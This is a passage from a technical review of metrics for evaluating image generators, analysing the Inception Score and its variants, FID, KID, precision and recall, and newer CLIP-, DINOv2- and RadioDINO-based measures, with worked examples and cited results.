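The network has ten labels for ten classes, so the maximum score is 10. Real test photographs score 9.18 with it and 11.25 with the ImageNet network. The marginal entropy cannot exceed ln 10, so the average conditional entropy of these photographs is at most ln(10/9.18), which is 0.086 nats or 0.12 bits. Barratt and Sharma measured 4.664 bits for CIFAR-10 photographs with the Inception network. The ten-class network therefore gives good images confident labels. It also limits a generator to a score at most 9% above that of real photographs, whereas Barratt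 and Sharma's altered images scored about 900 on the original scale.

The margin of 9% is still enough for ten confidently labelled pictures, one for each class, to score higher than the real test set. Rosca and colleagues knew about this weakness, and for faces they added a measure of variety based on the similarity measure MS-SSIM. Adding random noise to real faces raised their measured variety, so they looked for models whose variety was close to that of real faces, not as high as possible. They did not use the measure on CIFAR-10, because their models took no class labels and pictures of different classes look different anyway.

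A matched classifier also makes scores harder to compare between papers. Everyone can download the same Inception network, but each team trains its own matched classifier, and the score depends on how confident that classifier is. In the earlier cat-and-dog example, the classifier was 90% confident in its label for every image, and the score was 1.445. A second classifier that chose the same labels with 99% confidence would give the same images a score of 1.89.

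Training a classifier on the generator's own dataset requires labels, so Xu and colleagues had to switch from faces and bedrooms to CIFAR-10 to try it. They called this approach "not a practical choice" for GANs, which mostly learn from unlabelled images. When they instead used an untrained network with random weights, the Inception Score became meaningless.

The 16 classes that *Uncertainty in Neural Processes* built from CelebA's attributes avoid the problem, but the maximum score of 16 requires all 16 combinations to be equally common. For example, there must be as many young, smiling, black-haired men as older, unsmiling women with hair of another colour. Real faces are unlikely to divide so evenly, and if they don't, a generator that evens out the combinations can score higher than one that copies the data perfectly.

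### The Mode Score

Che, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Mode Regularized Generative Adversarial Networks*, tried to bring in the labels of the real data. Part of their motive was a mistake. They thought that a model which had collapsed to one very bad image could get a perfect Inception Score, but such a model gets the minimum of 1. They were right that the formula ignores how common each class is in the training data. Their Mode Score adds the overall label distribution of the training images, $p_{\text{train}}(y)$:

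$$\mathrm{MS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x) \,\|\, p_{\text{train}}(y)\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y) \,\|\, p_{\text{train}}(y)\big)\Big)$$

This looks like a comparison with real data, but the training labels cancel out. The proof is in Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2017), in *Inception Score, Label Smoothing, Gradient Vanishing and -log(D(x)) Alternative*, and again in the AM-GAN paper. Taking the logarithm and splitting both divergences gives four sums:

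$$\ln \mathrm{MS} = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y p(y|x) \ln p(y|x) - \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y p(y|x) \ln p_{\text{train}}(y) - \sum_y p(y) \ln p(y) + \sum_y p(y) \ln p_{\text{train}}(y)$$

As in the derivation of $\ln \mathrm{IS}$, the average in the second sum turns $p(y|x)$ into $p(y)$, so the second sum cancels the last one. This leaves $H(y) - H(y|x)$, which is $\ln \mathrm{IS}$.

Every score computed with the original formula is therefore an Inception Score. Che and colleagues used it with a digit classifier to compare GANs trained on MNIST, over a grid of 2,592 possible settings. The mistake mattered little there because the ten digits are about equally common. They also acknowledged that the score does not work well on LSUN, which they treated as unlabelled, or on CelebA, whose labels do not describe every kind of face.

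Xu and colleagues noticed the problem and changed the first divergence, so that it compares each image with the generated average, as in the Inception Score:

$$\mathrm{MS}' = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x) \,\|\, p(y)\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y) \,\|\, p_{\text{train}}(y)\big)\Big)$$

This score is the Inception Score multiplied by a penalty that is 1 if the generated labels have the same proportions as the training labels and less than 1 otherwise. Suppose 80% of the training images are cats and 20% are dogs, and a matched classifier is certain about every generated image.

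| Generated cats and dogs | IS and original Mode Score | Corrected Mode Score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% (correct) | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 67% and 33% | 1.89 | 1.80 |
| 50% and 50% | 2.00 | 1.60 |

The corrected score puts the even split last, as it should. But its favourite is a generator that makes a third of its images dogs instead of a fifth. The formula still contains the marginal entropy, which rises as the labels become more even, and the penalty only partly offsets it. With a certain classifier, the logarithm of the corrected score is

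$$2H(y) + \sum_y p(y) \ln p_{\text{train}}(y)$$

and this is highest when each label's share is proportional to the square root of its real share. Here the square roots of 0.8 and 0.2 are in the ratio 2 to 1.

In the experiments by Xu and colleagues on faces and bedrooms, the corrected score failed the same tests as the Inception Score. It missed copied training images because they have about the same mix of labels as new photographs of the same kind, so the penalty cannot separate the two. These tests used an ImageNet classifier. A classifier matched to the data might have done better on some of them, but not on detecting copies.

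### The AM Score

Zhou and colleagues removed the reward for even labels altogether. Their AM Score is

$$\mathrm{AM} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{train}}(y) \,\|\, p(y)\big) + H(y|x)$$

and lower is better. The minimum is zero, which a generator reaches if its labels have the same proportions as the training labels and the matched classifier is certain about every image. For the cats and dogs, the correct generator gets 0. The one with a third dogs gets 0.04 nats, and the even split gets $0.8 \ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 \ln(0.2/0.5)$, or 0.19 nats. All three are now in the right order.

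Losing a class raises the divergence sharply because the training distribution comes first in it. Suppose a generator stops making one of ten equally common classes, and the missing label keeps only 0.1% of the overall probability. The divergence is then 0.37 nats, whereas it would be 0.10 nats with the two distributions swapped.

An earlier score with the same name fails the example. In their shorter 2017 note, Zhou and colleagues defined the AM Score as

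$$\mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{train}}(y) \,\|\, p(y|x)\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{train}}(y) \,\|\, p(y)\big)$$

with higher values being better. If the classifier is 99% sure of each cat and dog, the correct generator gets 0.98 nats and the even split 1.61. If the classifier is completely certain, both get infinity. A reader who finds an AM Score in an old paper should check which formula it used.

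The published tests of the newer AM Score did not need its main advantage, which is handling classes of unequal size, because CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet both have classes of equal size. For $K$ equal classes, the score is close to $\ln K - \ln \mathrm{IS}$, where the Inception Score comes from the same matched classifier. The two differ only in the direction of the divergence, which hardly matters when the generated labels are nearly even, as they were on CIFAR-10. On that dataset, Zhou and colleagues report an AM Score of 0.13 nats for LabelGAN, of which 0.124 is conditional entropy, and 0.08 for AM-GAN, of which 0.079 is conditional entropy. For these models, the AM Score measured almost only how sure the classifier was about single images.

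The AM Score did that job fairly well. The score and both of its parts fell as training went on, and its curve was steadier than the Inception Score's curve for the same 50,000 images. Zhou and colleagues proposed using the AM Score to measure quality and the ImageNet version of the Inception Score to measure diversity. Using both scores makes sense because the AM Score cannot detect within-class collapse. It was better, at 0.05 nats instead of 0.08, for the version of AM-GAN that they suspected of slight collapse.

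The conversion to $\ln K - \ln \mathrm{IS}$ also shows that comparing scores from different classifiers can be misleading. Rosca and colleagues' score of 9.18 for real test photographs corresponds to an AM Score of about 0.086 nats. AM-GAN's 0.05 is lower, but this does not show that its images are better than photographs, because Zhou and colleagues used a different network, a DenseNet, and a more confident classifier lowers the score of any set of images.

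Knowing the real proportions of the labels also doesn't stop the score from rewarding absurd images that the classifier labels confidently. In Barratt and Sharma's example of two overlapping bell curves, the real data get an AM Score of about 0.49 nats. A generator that sends its output to plus and minus infinity gets a perfect 0, and one that picks any number between −100 and 100 gets about 0.02. All three have the right mix of labels, so the comparison with the training labels doesn't penalize either generator.

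Barratt and Sharma's method of adjusting pixels until a label becomes certain needs only a classifier's gradients, so it can also be applied to a matched classifier. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that adversarial images may be a problem for any measure based on a classifier, and left the issue for later work.

### Comparing images within a class

Gurumurthy, Sarvadevabhatla and Babu (2017), in *DeLiGAN*, went after the variety within classes that the other scores miss. They compare each image $x_i$ with other images $x_j$ that the classifier puts in the same class, instead of with the overall label distribution:

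$$\text{m-IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x_i}\, \mathbb{E}_{x_j}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x_i) \,\|\, p(y|x_j)\big)\Big)$$

The modified Inception Score is the average of scores computed separately for each class. If a generator makes the same picture every time for a given class, all the divergences are zero and the class scores 1. So the modified score detects the most extreme form of within-class collapse, even with a matched classifier.

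What it adds is easier to see after splitting the average. Let $\bar p$ be the average label distribution of the images in one class. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x_i}\, \mathbb{E}_{x_j}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x_i) \,\|\, p(y|x_j)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x_i) \,\|\, \bar p\big) + \mathbb{E}_{x_j}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\bar p \,\|\, p(y|x_j)\big)$$

The first part is the logarithm of the ordinary Inception Score for that class alone, and the second is never negative, so the modified score of a class is at least as high as its Inception Score. The modified score also has no maximum, because the divergence between two images grows without limit as the probability that the classifier gives one image's label on the other image approaches zero.

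Images in the same class share their most likely label, so the modified score can only measure differences in how the classifier spreads its uncertainty. For example, a classifier with the labels dog, cat and horse might give every picture a 90% probability of being a dog, then give half the pictures 9% for cat and 1% for horse, and the other half the reverse. The modified score is then 1.09. If the probability of dog is only 60%, and the remaining 40% is divided in the same 9-to-1 ratio, the score rises to 1.42. If the classifier gives every picture a 100% probability of being a dog, the score is 1, however varied the dogs are. Gurumurthy and colleagues meant the score to reflect quality as well as variety, but here it rises as the pictures become harder to recognise.

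They used it to test DeLiGAN, a GAN for small datasets that draws its random input from a mixture of bell curves. They trained DeLiGAN and an ordinary GAN on only 2,000 CIFAR-10 images. DeLiGAN averaged 2.28 and the ordinary GAN averaged 2.15. DeLiGAN scored higher in seven of the ten classes, but most of its lead comes from horses, where it scored 3.63 against 2.12. Over the other nine classes, the averages are 2.13 and 2.09. The results include no score for real photographs, so a reader cannot tell whether 3.63 reflects unusually varied horses or unusually odd ones.

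### A softmax over CLIP embeddings

In *iADD*, Neupane, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) compute an Inception Score without a classifier. They train Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, to follow its prompts more closely without losing variety. They measure variety with an Inception Score that uses CLIP, a network that maps images and captions to vectors, called embeddings, placing an image close to captions that fit it. They pass each generated image's embedding through a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to one, and use the result as $p(y|x)$ in the standard formula. The method follows an earlier paper on the same kind of training.

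In a classifier, output number 207 stands for a particular label because training raised that output whenever the label was correct. The coordinates of a CLIP embedding don't correspond to labels in this way. CLIP matches images to captions by the angle between their embeddings. If we rotated all the image and caption embeddings together, the angles and matches would stay the same, but the coordinates would change, and so would the score.

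Two images with two-coordinate embeddings are enough to show this. If the embeddings are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the softmax gives (0.73, 0.27) and (0.27, 0.73), and the score is 1.12. Rotating both embeddings by 45 degrees lowers the score to 1.05, and doubling their original lengths instead raises it to 1.39. Neither change affects the angle between the embeddings.

This score may work as a crude measure of variety, because it is 1 if all the images have the same embedding and usually rises as the embeddings spread out. It cannot measure quality, though Neupane and colleagues write that a higher score also indicates better images. A low-entropy softmax here means only that one coordinate is much larger than the others, which does not show that the image contains a recognisable object.

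Their scores all lie between about 1.25 and 1.36, each computed from 1,080 images. The original model scores 1.351 on the main task and iADD scores 1.324. These scores are on a different scale from the CIFAR-10 scores of 8 or 9 that readers may be used to, so the gap does not show that these models are worse.

For one group of prompts, the CLIP-based score can be checked against the average visual difference between images made from the same prompt, which Neupane and colleagues also report, measured with LPIPS. Across the five methods compared, the rank correlation between the two measures is only 0.1, and the method with the highest CLIP-based score has the second-lowest LPIPS. A perfect match was unlikely, because there are only five methods and LPIPS ignores differences between prompts. Neupane and colleagues doubt the score for images with strict perspective, and ran a study with human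 raters instead. The raters preferred iADD's images to those of the older methods, and that evidence does not depend on the score.

CLIP could supply real class probabilities. A researcher would write one caption for each class, measure how close an image's embedding is to each caption's, and apply the softmax to those similarities. Rotating the embeddings would then not change the score, and the method would work for faces or bedrooms without a labelled dataset. However, the score would depend on the captions, just as the CelebA score depends on which four attributes define the classes.

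## Measures that compare generated images with real ones

All the scores so far use only the labels that a classifier predicts. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) instead compares generated images with real ones, using activations from a late layer of the same Inception network. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues call it the primary metric for ranking image generators.

### How FID works

Heusel and colleagues started from the fact that two distributions are the same only if every function in a large enough family has the same average under both. Nobody can check every function, so they checked the means and covariances of the network's features. The covariance of two features measures how far they rise and fall together. The calculation has four steps:

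1. Run the real images through the Inception network and keep the 2,048 activations of its last pooling layer for each image.
2. Compute the mean $\mu_r$ of these vectors and their covariance matrix $C_r$.
3. Do the same for 50,000 generated images, which gives $\mu_g$ and $C_g$.
4. Treat each set as a multidimensional bell curve with that mean and covariance, and compute the squared Fréchet distance between the two curves:

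$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(C_r + C_g - 2(C_r C_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

Tr is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The result is the smallest average squared distance that the points of one bell curve would have to move to turn it into the other. Lower is better, and at zero the means and covariances match exactly. Heusel and colleagues show faces from one GAN with FIDs between 500 and 13, and faces from a better GAN with an FID of 3.

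With a single feature, the covariance matrix is just the variance, and the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{FID} = (\mu_r - \mu_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose the feature responds to fur, and its values for real images follow a bell curve with mean 5 and standard deviation 2.

| Generator | Mean | Standard deviation | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the real images | 5 | 2 | 0 |
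| Too little fur on every image | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Half the real variety | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| One typical image, repeated | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Two images, with values 3 and 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

The last generator makes only two different images and still gets a perfect FID, because the values 3 and 7 have the same mean and standard deviation as the bell curve. Two images could not get a perfect FID with 2,048 features, because their covariance matrix would describe variation in only one direction. But even with that many features, FID does not measure any difference that leaves the means and covariances unchanged.

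### The faults it removes

FID compares generated images with real ones, so a generator does not improve its score by producing milk cans when the real images are bedrooms. FID also did well in the earlier tests on damaged faces and real bedrooms, where the Inception Score was unreliable.

When a measure uses features instead of class probabilities, differences between images with the same label affect the result. If the classifier gave every image in the table above the same label distribution, the Inception Score would be 1 in all five rows.

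Within-class collapse also raises FID. For example, a dataset might contain equal numbers of horses and ships. One feature averages 2 for horses and 8 for ships, a background feature has the same average in both classes, and each feature has a standard deviation of 1 within a class. If a generator makes only one typical horse and one typical ship, the first feature's standard deviation falls from 3.16 to 3, which adds only 0.03 to the FID. The background feature's standard deviation falls from 1 to 0, which adds 1. A matched classifier that labels both images with certainty would give the same generator an Inception Score of 2, the maximum for two classes.

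In Gulrajani and colleagues' memorisation test, a GAN was much harder to beat on FID than on the Inception Score, but a fairly small set of stored photographs still beat it on FID.

### How closely FID is tied to ImageNet

The 2,048 features come just before the end of the network, which multiplies them by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and applies a softmax to get the class probabilities. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues argue that the features therefore correspond almost directly to ImageNet's classes, and that the network can discard anything that doesn't help tell those classes apart.

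*The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* computed the statistics of 49,999 generated images, added one more, and measured how strongly the FID depended on each region of the added image. The paper used this method to find which parts of a picture matter to FID, including its finding about accessories on faces.

They then tested whether matching those labels alone would improve the FID. They found the most likely label of each of 50,000 real images and counted how often each label occurred. Without changing the generator, a GAN called StyleGAN2, they generated images and threw away any whose label had already reached its count in the real set. To check whether the selected images were better, they also computed the Fréchet distance with features from ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, and from CLIP, which learned from images and captions.

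| Dataset | FID, random images | FID, labels matched | Change in FID | Change with ResNet-50 | Change with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (FFHQ) | 5.30 | 4.70 | −11.3% | −8.5% | −0.7% |
| Cats (LSUN) | 8.25 | 7.37 | −10.7% | −8.4% | −1.2% |
| Cars (LSUN) | 5.65 | 5.17 | −8.5% | −3.2% | −0.3% |
| Places (LSUN) | 12.96 | 11.76 | −9.3% | −10.5% | −1.1% |
| Dogs (AFHQ-v2) | 10.25 | 9.39 | −8.4% | −3.8% | −2.1% |

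A set of faces with the right share of bow ties and mortarboards is a little closer to the real set, so one could defend the lower FIDs. But the CLIP column suggests that this improvement is tiny, and both ImageNet classifiers exaggerate it.

A stronger version of the experiment generated 250,000 candidates, weighted them to minimise the FID, and drew 50,000 images according to those weights. This lowered the FID far more, again without changing the generator.

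A model can also accidentally get a better FID than the quality of its images warrants. Some GANs use a discriminator pretrained on ImageNet, and Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that one of them, FastGAN, had an FID comparable to StyleGAN2's although people rated its images as worse. They attribute this to ImageNet features leaking from the discriminator into the generated images. FID rewards labels that appear in the same proportions as in the real images, which is a much better target than the even spread of labels that the Inception Score rewards, but for faces both scores depend on accessories.

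### Damage that FID ranks in the wrong order

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2018), in *An Improved Evaluation Framework for Generative Adversarial Networks*, also traced the problem to ImageNet's classes. They ran the 5,000 bird photographs in CIFAR-10 through the Inception network. The most common label was "fox squirrel", at 10.1%, followed by four kinds of bird: limpkin, black stork, black grouse and brambling. "Fox squirrel" is also among the ten most common labels for CIFAR-10 as a whole, and at least some of the images given that label are therefore birds. Features that separate a limpkin from a grouse are of little use for judging birds in general and no use for judging faces.

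On CelebA, they altered 10,000 real faces in three ways and computed the FID of each set:

- Mild random noise on every pixel gave an FID of 75.9.
- Covering seven of 64 square patches with a colour from the same face gave 74.3.
- Cutting the face into 16 blocks and swapping blocks twice gave 70.9.

Human viewers would put these in the opposite order, with the noisy faces best and the rearranged ones worst. The paper describes no panel of judges, but few people would prefer a face with its blocks out of place to a slightly grainy one. The FIDs differ by only 5 points, so FID rates the three kinds of damage as about equally bad, which is itself a failure. Features from an autoencoder (a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them) trained on CelebA itself put the three sets in the right order, but features from a GAN's discriminator did not.

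Liu and colleagues also objected that the FID fits one bell curve to all the features, even when the dataset has several classes whose features form separate clusters. They took the features of the MNIST test digits, found the two directions in which the features varied most, and swapped each digit's standardised positions along them. The means and covariances stayed the same, so the FID between the original and altered features was zero, although the altered features no longer described the same digits.

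The Class-Aware Fréchet Distance (CAFD) uses the features of a matched classifier, computes a Fréchet distance for each class and averages the results. It rose from 0 to 539.8 on the altered features. When those features were turned back into images, many looked like two digits at once. The resulting images had nearly the same FID as ordinary GAN samples (72.8 and 73.1), but their CAFD was 468.6, compared with 201.4 for the GAN samples.

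CAFD needs labels, and its values are comparable only if every team uses the same classifier. It also needs many images per class. The CAFD between MNIST's real training digits and its test digits was 99.8, about half the GAN's value. It was probably this high partly because the test set has only about 1,000 images of each digit, too few for a reliable covariance matrix of the classifier's 1,024 features.

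### Kernels and small samples

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) avoids the bell curves. It uses a kernel, $k$, a function that measures how similar two feature vectors are:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(r, r')} + \overline{k(g, g')} - 2\,\overline{k(r, g)}$$

The bars denote averages over pairs of different real images, pairs of different generated images, and pairs of one real and one generated image. For example, real images might have an average similarity of 0.3 to one another and to generated images, while generated images have an average similarity of 0.5 to one another because they are repetitive. The result is then 0.3 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.2. If all three averages are equal, the result is zero.

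*Demystifying MMD GANs* proposed the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), the squared MMD between the Inception features of real and generated images, computed with a polynomial kernel. The kernel is usually cubic, so KID compares averages of products of up to three features. KID would still miss the generator with the two values 3 and 7, because those values are symmetric around 5, like the bell curve. An MMD with a Gaussian kernel, which falls off with the distance between two feature vectors, is zero only if the distributions are identical.

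KID's practical advantage is on small sets of images. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera (2026), in *M3-Score*, scored one generator of brain scans with different numbers of images. Its average FID was 169.5 with 25 images and 67.3 with 500. A visibly worse generator had an FID of 173.4 with 500 images, so a reader comparing that score with the first generator's 25-image score could mistake the two generators for equally good. Over the same range, the researchers' own measure, an MMD, varied by only 5%. However, its individual results were noisier than FID's below 500 images, so FID remains reasonable for comparing models within one project at a fixed number of images.

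Unlike the Inception Score, the Kernel Inception Distance (KID) takes account of real data and of variety within classes, but it still relies on the Inception network, which was trained on ImageNet. Stein and colleagues found that the Fréchet and kernel distances ranked models almost identically whenever they used the same network. Changing only the distance therefore does little to fix the mismatch between ImageNet and other datasets.

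### The nearest-neighbour test

Another approach measures how easily real and generated images can be told apart. The nearest-neighbour test pools equal numbers of both, finds each image's nearest neighbour in a feature space, and predicts that the two come from the same source. Accuracy near 50% means the sets are well mixed, and accuracy near 100% means the generated images lie apart from the real ones.

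The nearest-neighbour test can detect both repetition and memorisation. Near-copies of a generated image are one another's nearest neighbours, so the test correctly classifies them as generated. If the generated set contains a copy of every real image in the pool, each image's nearest neighbour comes from the other source and the accuracy is 0%. Detecting memorisation this way requires training images in the pool, because copies of them would look like any other good images next to a held-out set.

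Accuracy should be reported separately for real and generated images. If a generator collapses to images in the middle of the real data, the test could classify 100% of the generated images correctly and close to 0% of the real ones, and the average of about 50% would look perfect. Like FID, the test also misses differences that its feature space doesn't capture.

### Precision and recall

An FID of 20 may come from poor images or from too little variety. Precision and recall, which Sajjadi and colleagues proposed for generative models, measure these two problems separately. In the common version, a sphere around each image in feature space extends to the image's $k$-th nearest neighbour in the same set. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside the spheres of the real images, and recall is the share of real images that fall inside the spheres of the generated ones.

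In *Beyond Realism*, Simionescu and Costa (2026) measured FID and recall for models trained on CIFAR-10. A small StyleGAN2 and a transformer-based diffusion model had nearly equal FIDs, at 19.3 and 20.1. The GAN's recall was 0.002 and the diffusion model's was 0.065, so the GAN covered almost none of the real images.

Recall can wrongly rise when the generated images are few and far apart, because the spheres around them grow and can take in more real images. When Nishankar and colleagues removed 80% of a set of generated brain scans, recall rose from 0.086 to 0.308. An alternative called coverage draws the spheres around the real images and measures the fraction that contain a generated one. In the same test, coverage correctly fell from 0.384 to 0.152.

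The experiment tested how recall depends on the number of images, because the removed scans were a random sample. The paper presents it as a test of dropped modes, meaning kinds of image that a generator stops making. The result is a good reason to use the same number of images for every model, but it doesn't show that recall rises when a model loses whole kinds of image and still generates a full set.

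### Training a classifier on generated images

One way to evaluate a generator is to train a classifier on its images and test it on real photographs, where it should work if the generated images are good substitutes for real ones. The test needs labelled data and a generator that takes the class as an input. It uses the dataset's own labels instead of ImageNet's, and it penalises a loss of variety within a class if that variety helps distinguish the classes.

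GUIDE, the protocol that Simionescu and Costa published in November 2026, builds on this idea. It has four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

- Quality is the result of a classifier trained only on generated images, divided by that of one trained only on real images. Both face the same real test images.
- Utility is the gain from adding generated images to the real training set, divided by the gain from adding the same number of new real images. If new real images raise the result from 0.50 to 0.54 and generated ones raise it to 0.51, Utility is 0.25.
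- Indistinguishability is 1 if a classifier cannot separate real from generated images and 0 if it separates them perfectly.
- Similarity is high if the nearest neighbours of images in each class are an even mix of real and generated ones.

In controlled tests on artificial data, Simionescu and Costa replaced a growing share of the generated set with copies of training examples. Similarity rose and Utility fell, while Quality showed no consistent trend. Copies can therefore score well on resemblance while adding nothing to the training data. Neither the Inception Score nor FID separates these two properties.

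The table gives their results for six of the nine CIFAR-10 models.

| Model | IS | FID | Recall | Quality | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM (diffusion) | 2.02 | 6.67 | 0.122 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Transformer2D (diffusion) | 1.76 | 20.13 | 0.065 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| StyleGAN2-lite | 1.96 | 19.26 | 0.002 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| DCGAN | 2.04 | 21.62 | 0.078 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| WGAN-GP | 1.65 | 42.62 | 0.017 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
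| Convolutional VAE | 1.29 | 182.67 | 0.000 | 0.76 | 0.00 |

DCGAN has the highest Inception Score of the nine models and the lowest Quality. Across the nine, the rank correlation with Quality is 0.12 for the Inception Score and 0.58 for FID. The Inception Scores are near 2, far below the 8 or 9 usual on CIFAR-10, so the set-up probably differed from the standard one. These results are therefore weak evidence against the standard Inception Score.

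DCGAN also came first on Indistinguishability, with 0.45, which corresponds to a classifier that is right about 78% of the time. A model can therefore do well on one of GUIDE's measures and badly on another, and reporting all four shows this.

The results depend on the task, the classifier and the split of the data. In the controlled tests, half the runs failed the Utility threshold with one simple classifier and none did with another. Quality can also fail to detect collapse when the task is easy. When the task was only to classify points as typical or unusual, Quality stayed at 1.00 even as duplicates replaced the whole generated set. Simionescu and Costa's thresholds are not formal confidence bounds, and the protocol has not yet been run on faces or ImageNet.

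### CLIP and DINOv2 features

For data without labels, the more direct remedy is to use a network trained on something other than ImageNet's classes, such as CLIP or DINOv2. DINOv2's training used no labels or text; instead, one copy of the network learned to reproduce the outputs of another copy for the same image.

Stein and colleagues compared networks used to compute the Fréchet distance by finding which parts of an image most affected it. With the Inception network, the important part of a bedroom image was a single object. A newer classifier had the same problem despite being trained on about 22,000 ImageNet classes. With CLIP, the important parts were the main objects, such as the bed, or the eyes and lips of a face. With DINOv2, they usually covered the structure of the whole image as well as its main objects.

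"Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics and their unfair treatment of diffusion models" concluded that replacing the Inception network with DINOv2 resolved the disagreement between the Fréchet distance and human judges. It found a smaller version of CLIP, which others had recommended, less suitable. It also found that diffusion models do not trade variety for realism, which could have explained their poor Fréchet Inception Distances.

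Given the size of the study, this is the best evidence for any replacement for the Inception Score. But the participants judged only realism, so agreement with them doesn't show that a measure handles variety or rule out that a model copied its training images. Stein and colleagues found clear evidence of memorised training images on CIFAR-10, and none of the existing measures could distinguish memorisation from other faults.

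CMMD, which Jayasumana and colleagues proposed in 2024, compares the CLIP features of generated and real images using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) with a Gaussian kernel. It doesn't assume that the features are normally distributed or rely on ImageNet classes, but it does require choosing a kernel width.

*APEX* (Gallegati, Bianchini and colleagues, May 2026) removes that choice too, by using the sliced Wasserstein distance. The method projects all the feature vectors onto a random direction, which turns each image into a single number. It sorts the real and the generated numbers, pairs them in order and averages the squared differences. It repeats this for many random directions, 512 in the paper's timing tests, and averages the results. In the example with the bell curve and the two values 3 and 7, this kind of distance gives 1.62, where FID gives 0.

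They tested the measure with CLIP features and with DINOv2 features on six datasets, including faces, skin lesions, chest X-rays and satellite photographs. They damaged the images in various ways and counted a kind and level of damage as detected if the distance was larger than the distance normally found between random halves of the undamaged data.

| Measure | Damage detected, all datasets | Faces | Chest X-rays | Rank correlation with ratings of AI-generated images |
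|---|---|---|---|---|
| APEX with CLIP | 96.7% | 93.3% | 96.7% | 0.63 |
| CMMD | 96.7% | 93.3% | 96.7% | 0.63 |
| APEX with DINOv2 | 93.3% | 86.7% | 100% | 0.71 |
| MMD with DINOv2 | 93.3% | 86.7% | 100% | 0.71 |
| KID | 89.4% | 86.7% | 96.7% | 0.13 |
| FID | 87.2% | 86.7% | 96.7% | 0.37 |

With the same features, APEX and MMD did equally well, so the improvement over FID came from the network. As a distance, APEX still had advantages over CMMD, since its values varied less between random samples and were more consistent across datasets.

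FID also performed better than its reputation suggests. It matched APEX-CLIP on chest X-rays, and on ratings of deliberately damaged images its rank correlation was 0.85, against 0.83 and 0.81 for the two versions of APEX. The gap between FID and APEX appeared on images from modern generators, but that comparison is small, since the reported p-values imply about 20 groups of images. LPIPS, a measure meant for pairs of matching images, got the highest correlation there, 0.75, even though each generated image was paired only with an unrelated photograph, which is another reason to treat the comparison cautiously. Gallegati and colleagues ask for more human ratings and note that APEX is only as good as the network that supplies its features.

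### Medical images

Medical scans differ from ImageNet more than faces do, so a specialised network should help most with them. M3-Score (September 2026) uses RadioDINO, a network trained without labels on about 1.35 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images. Nishankar and colleagues report three numbers, each from a different depth of the network. An MMD measures fidelity, coverage measures variety, and the share of generated images unusually close to a real one measures memorisation. They take real slices from as many different patients as possible, because neighbouring slices from one patient are nearly identical.

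They compared 500 real brain scans with five other sets. Fidelity got worse in the expected order.

| Compared with real brain MRI | Fidelity distance (lower is better) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Real scans of other patients | 0 | 0.970 |
| Diffusion model trained on the same data | 0.073 | 0.384 |
| Weaker generator of brain MRI | 0.216 | 0.002 |
| Generated chest CT | 0.398 | 0 |
| Generated retina photographs | 0.459 | 0 |

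The diffusion model shows why separate numbers for plausibility and coverage are useful, since its scans were plausible but covered only 38% of the real ones. The researchers also scored single images by their distance from the average real scan. A real scan was closer to that average than a scan generated by this model 82% of the time with RadioDINO, 56% with the Inception network and 58% with CLIP, where chance is 50%.

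FID also ranked the diffusion model, the weaker generator and the chest CT correctly. CMMD rated chest CT as closer to the real brain MRI scans than the weaker generator's images were, so switching to CLIP does not necessarily improve the comparison outside everyday photographs. The weaker generator made a different type of MRI from the reference scans, which may partly explain CMMD's ranking.

When the researchers put a black square in the middle of real brain scans, M3's fidelity distance was 0.044, lower than the 0.073 for undamaged scans from the diffusion model. This should worry potential users because a radiologist would notice the square at once, although the paper presents the result as robustness to artefacts. FID rose from 68 to 213. M3 also gave a distance of zero for moderate noise inside tumours and responded only when the noise was stronger.

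Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge that they tested M3 mainly on one public brain dataset, using synthetic damage, and have not shown that it detects missing or invented tumours. They also cite a study by Woodland and colleagues of sixteen generators and four kinds of medical image, in which networks trained on ImageNet agreed with experts better than networks trained on the same radiology collection that RadioDINO uses. Those networks were ordinary classifiers, so the finding may not apply to RadioDINO, but it means that a specialised network needs to be checked against expert ratings.

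### Choosing a measure

For every kind of data in the table, the score of held-out real images shows how much a model could improve, if both scores are computed with the same code and the same number of images.

| Images | Measure with the best support | What to report beside it |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Fréchet distance with DINOv2 features, especially between GANs and diffusion models; FID for comparison with older papers | Recall or coverage, the accuracy of a classifier trained on the generated images, and a search for copied training images |
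| Faces | Fréchet distance with DINOv2 features | FID, coverage and human ratings |
| Bedrooms and other single scenes | Fréchet distance with DINOv2 features | FID or, for small sets, KID; coverage; the nearest training images to a sample of the output |
| Medical images | No settled choice; FID and M3-Score both ordered brain scans correctly | Ratings by specialists, coverage, and the number of patients in the real set |
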